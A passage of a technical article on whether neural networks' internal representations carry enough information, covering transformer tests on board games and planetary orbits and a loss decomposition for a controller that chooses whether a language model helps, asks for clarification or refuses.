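| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.468 | 0.896 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2, trained on games | 0.653 | 0.694 | 97.0% |

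Mamba-2 is a newer design that, like a recurrent network, updates an internal summary after each token. All the trained networks almost always predicted legal moves, and 99.9 per cent of the transformer's top predictions were legal. However, none came close to perfect on both measures.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike when both allowed the same legal moves. For the trained transformer, the score for telling boards apart was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true board.

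These networks seem biased towards the distinctions that matter for the next token, whereas Shai and colleagues found that transformers kept finer ones. The results are compatible because a regression on all layers can find a distinction that has little influence when the network learns from 100 examples. The tasks also differed greatly in size.

The last column supports this reading. Training on games made the transformer much more accurate at identifying the majority colour, which depends only on the board, although neither of its inductive-bias scores rose. The trained transformer must therefore have held information about the board in a form it could use after enough further training. Across the networks, better scores did correlate with better performance on such tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task and how Vafa and colleagues measured performance.

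A network can also score imperfectly even if it represents the full board. If it gives different answers for two move lists that lead to the same board, it is relying on something besides the board, such as the order of the moves. Its representation then isn't minimal, but it may still be sufficient. A network that encodes every square correctly might also give similar answers for boards that differ in only a few squares, even though the random labels of those boards are unrelated.

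The scores also depend on the amount of new training. With 10 labelled examples, the transformer scored 0.862 for treating the same board alike and 0.363 for telling boards apart. With 500 examples, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing networks under the same conditions.

In their best-known test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them.

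The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues ran a program on them that searches for a formula to fit data, and it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One law made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. When a simple model with the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

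The comparison was somewhat uneven, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. The mass therefore can't be inferred from positions alone, and predicting them doesn't require it. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by giving the network two correct forces from each test system, which in principle determine the constant part of the formula. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it again failed to recover the law. The tests are good evidence that accurate predictions of positions didn't lead this network to generalize by Newton's law, but they don't show which parts of the state its layers had lost.

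### Separating missing information from poor use of it

A system can also make bad decisions because it misuses a good representation. Li and Shen separated these causes for the controller, described in the section on Le Cam's measure, that decides whether a language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller's on/off features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that reconstructs a model's internal values using only a few active features at a time.

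Li and Shen compare four average losses. $R_{\text{full}}$ is the lowest loss possible with full information about each case, and $R_V$ is the lowest possible with the controller's input $V$. $R_{\mathcal D}$ is the lowest possible if the controller must also choose its rule from a limited family $\mathcal D$, and $R_{\hat\delta}$ is the loss of the rule that it actually learned. The excess loss then splits into three parts:

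$$R_{\hat\delta} - R_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{(R_V - R_{\text{full}})}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{(R_{\mathcal D} - R_V)}_{\text{restricted rules}} + \underbrace{(R_{\hat\delta} - R_{\mathcal D})}_{\text{fitting error}}.$$

None of the parts can be negative, because each step removes an option the controller had. Calculating $R_V$ means grouping all cases that give the controller the same input and finding the best single response for each group.

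For example, two requests to the language model SmolLM2 fell under the same policy, and both selected features were off for both requests. One request asked for help with an accessible meeting and a referral, and the other asked for fabricated documents. The table shows the human raters' loss for each response.

| Request | Ask for clarification | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
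| Fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

With full information, the controller would help with the first request and refuse the second, for an average loss of 0.05. If it can't distinguish the two requests, its best option is to refuse both, for an average loss of 0.3125. No amount of training on the same input could remove this difference of 0.2625.

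Li and Shen calculated all three parts for the language model Qwen2.5, using automatic scores on 96 cases and a controller that didn't see the policy.

| Input | Missing information | Restricted rules | Fitting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features from layer 17 | 0.156 | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| 16 features from layer 19 | 0.060 | 0.047 | 0.022 |

With two features, most of the excess loss came from missing information, so a better controller would have helped little. With 16 features, more than half came from the other two parts. Allowing rules to depend on pairs of features, not only on weighted sums, reduced the second part from 0.047 to 0.007. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of training cases from 16 to 144 reduced the average fitting error from 0.130 to zero, but those 144 cases were the entire fixed set that Li and Shen sampled from.

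The human ratings covered only SmolLM2. Two raters scored 528 responses, three for each of 176 cases, and discussed 100 of them to settle disagreements. Li and Shen tested two sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. The table shows the loss from missing information for two binary features.

| Cases | Autoencoder | Features only | Features and policy | 95% interval with policy |
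|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 from new policy areas | First | 0.1484 | 0.1166 | 0.088 to 0.142 |
| 96 from new policy areas | Second | 0.1334 | 0.1082 | 0.086 to 0.130 |
| 80 from the original set | First | 0.0776 | 0.0345 | 0.018 to 0.053 |
| 80 from the original set | Second | 0.0990 | 0.0353 | 0.015 to 0.059 |

Telling the controller which policy applied reduced the loss but didn't remove it. The gaps are smaller for the original set, but the 96 new cases are the fairer test because the original set included policy areas that Li and Shen had used to select the features.

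Two on/off features can produce four codes, and there are only three responses, so an encoder designed for this task could transmit the best response. The gap therefore comes from the particular features, which Li and Shen had ranked one at a time rather than choosing the best pair. The gap also doesn't show that SmolLM2 itself lacked the information, because the model's internal values may have held it until the autoencoder, the selection of features or the reduction to on and off removed it.

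Errors in the ratings can also make information look more valuable than it is. Suppose all three responses are equally good in every case, but each rating is 0.1 above or below the true loss with equal probability. With full information, one picks the response with the lowest rating in each case, and that rating averages 0.075 below the true loss. In a large group of merged cases, the errors average out and no response looks better than the others. The calculated gap would then be about 0.075, although no useful information is missing.

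Li and Shen acknowledge that minimizing noisy scores can distort the gap, and that their intervals don't account for errors in the ratings. The intervals show only the variation from resampling the policy areas. The automatic scores for SmolLM2 agreed only weakly with the human ones (a rank correlation of 0.379) and gave smaller gaps on the 96 new cases, 0.046 and 0.043 with the policy supplied.

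The gap shrinks as the controller is given more features, and with enough features it often reaches zero on the cases tested. But once every case has its own code, a table of the best response for each code automatically removes the gap, just as any invertible layer is sufficient. Such a table has no entry for a new code. With 16 features in Qwen2.5, the 96 test cases already produced 49 different codes, and about a fifth of the cases had a code that never appeared in the training data.
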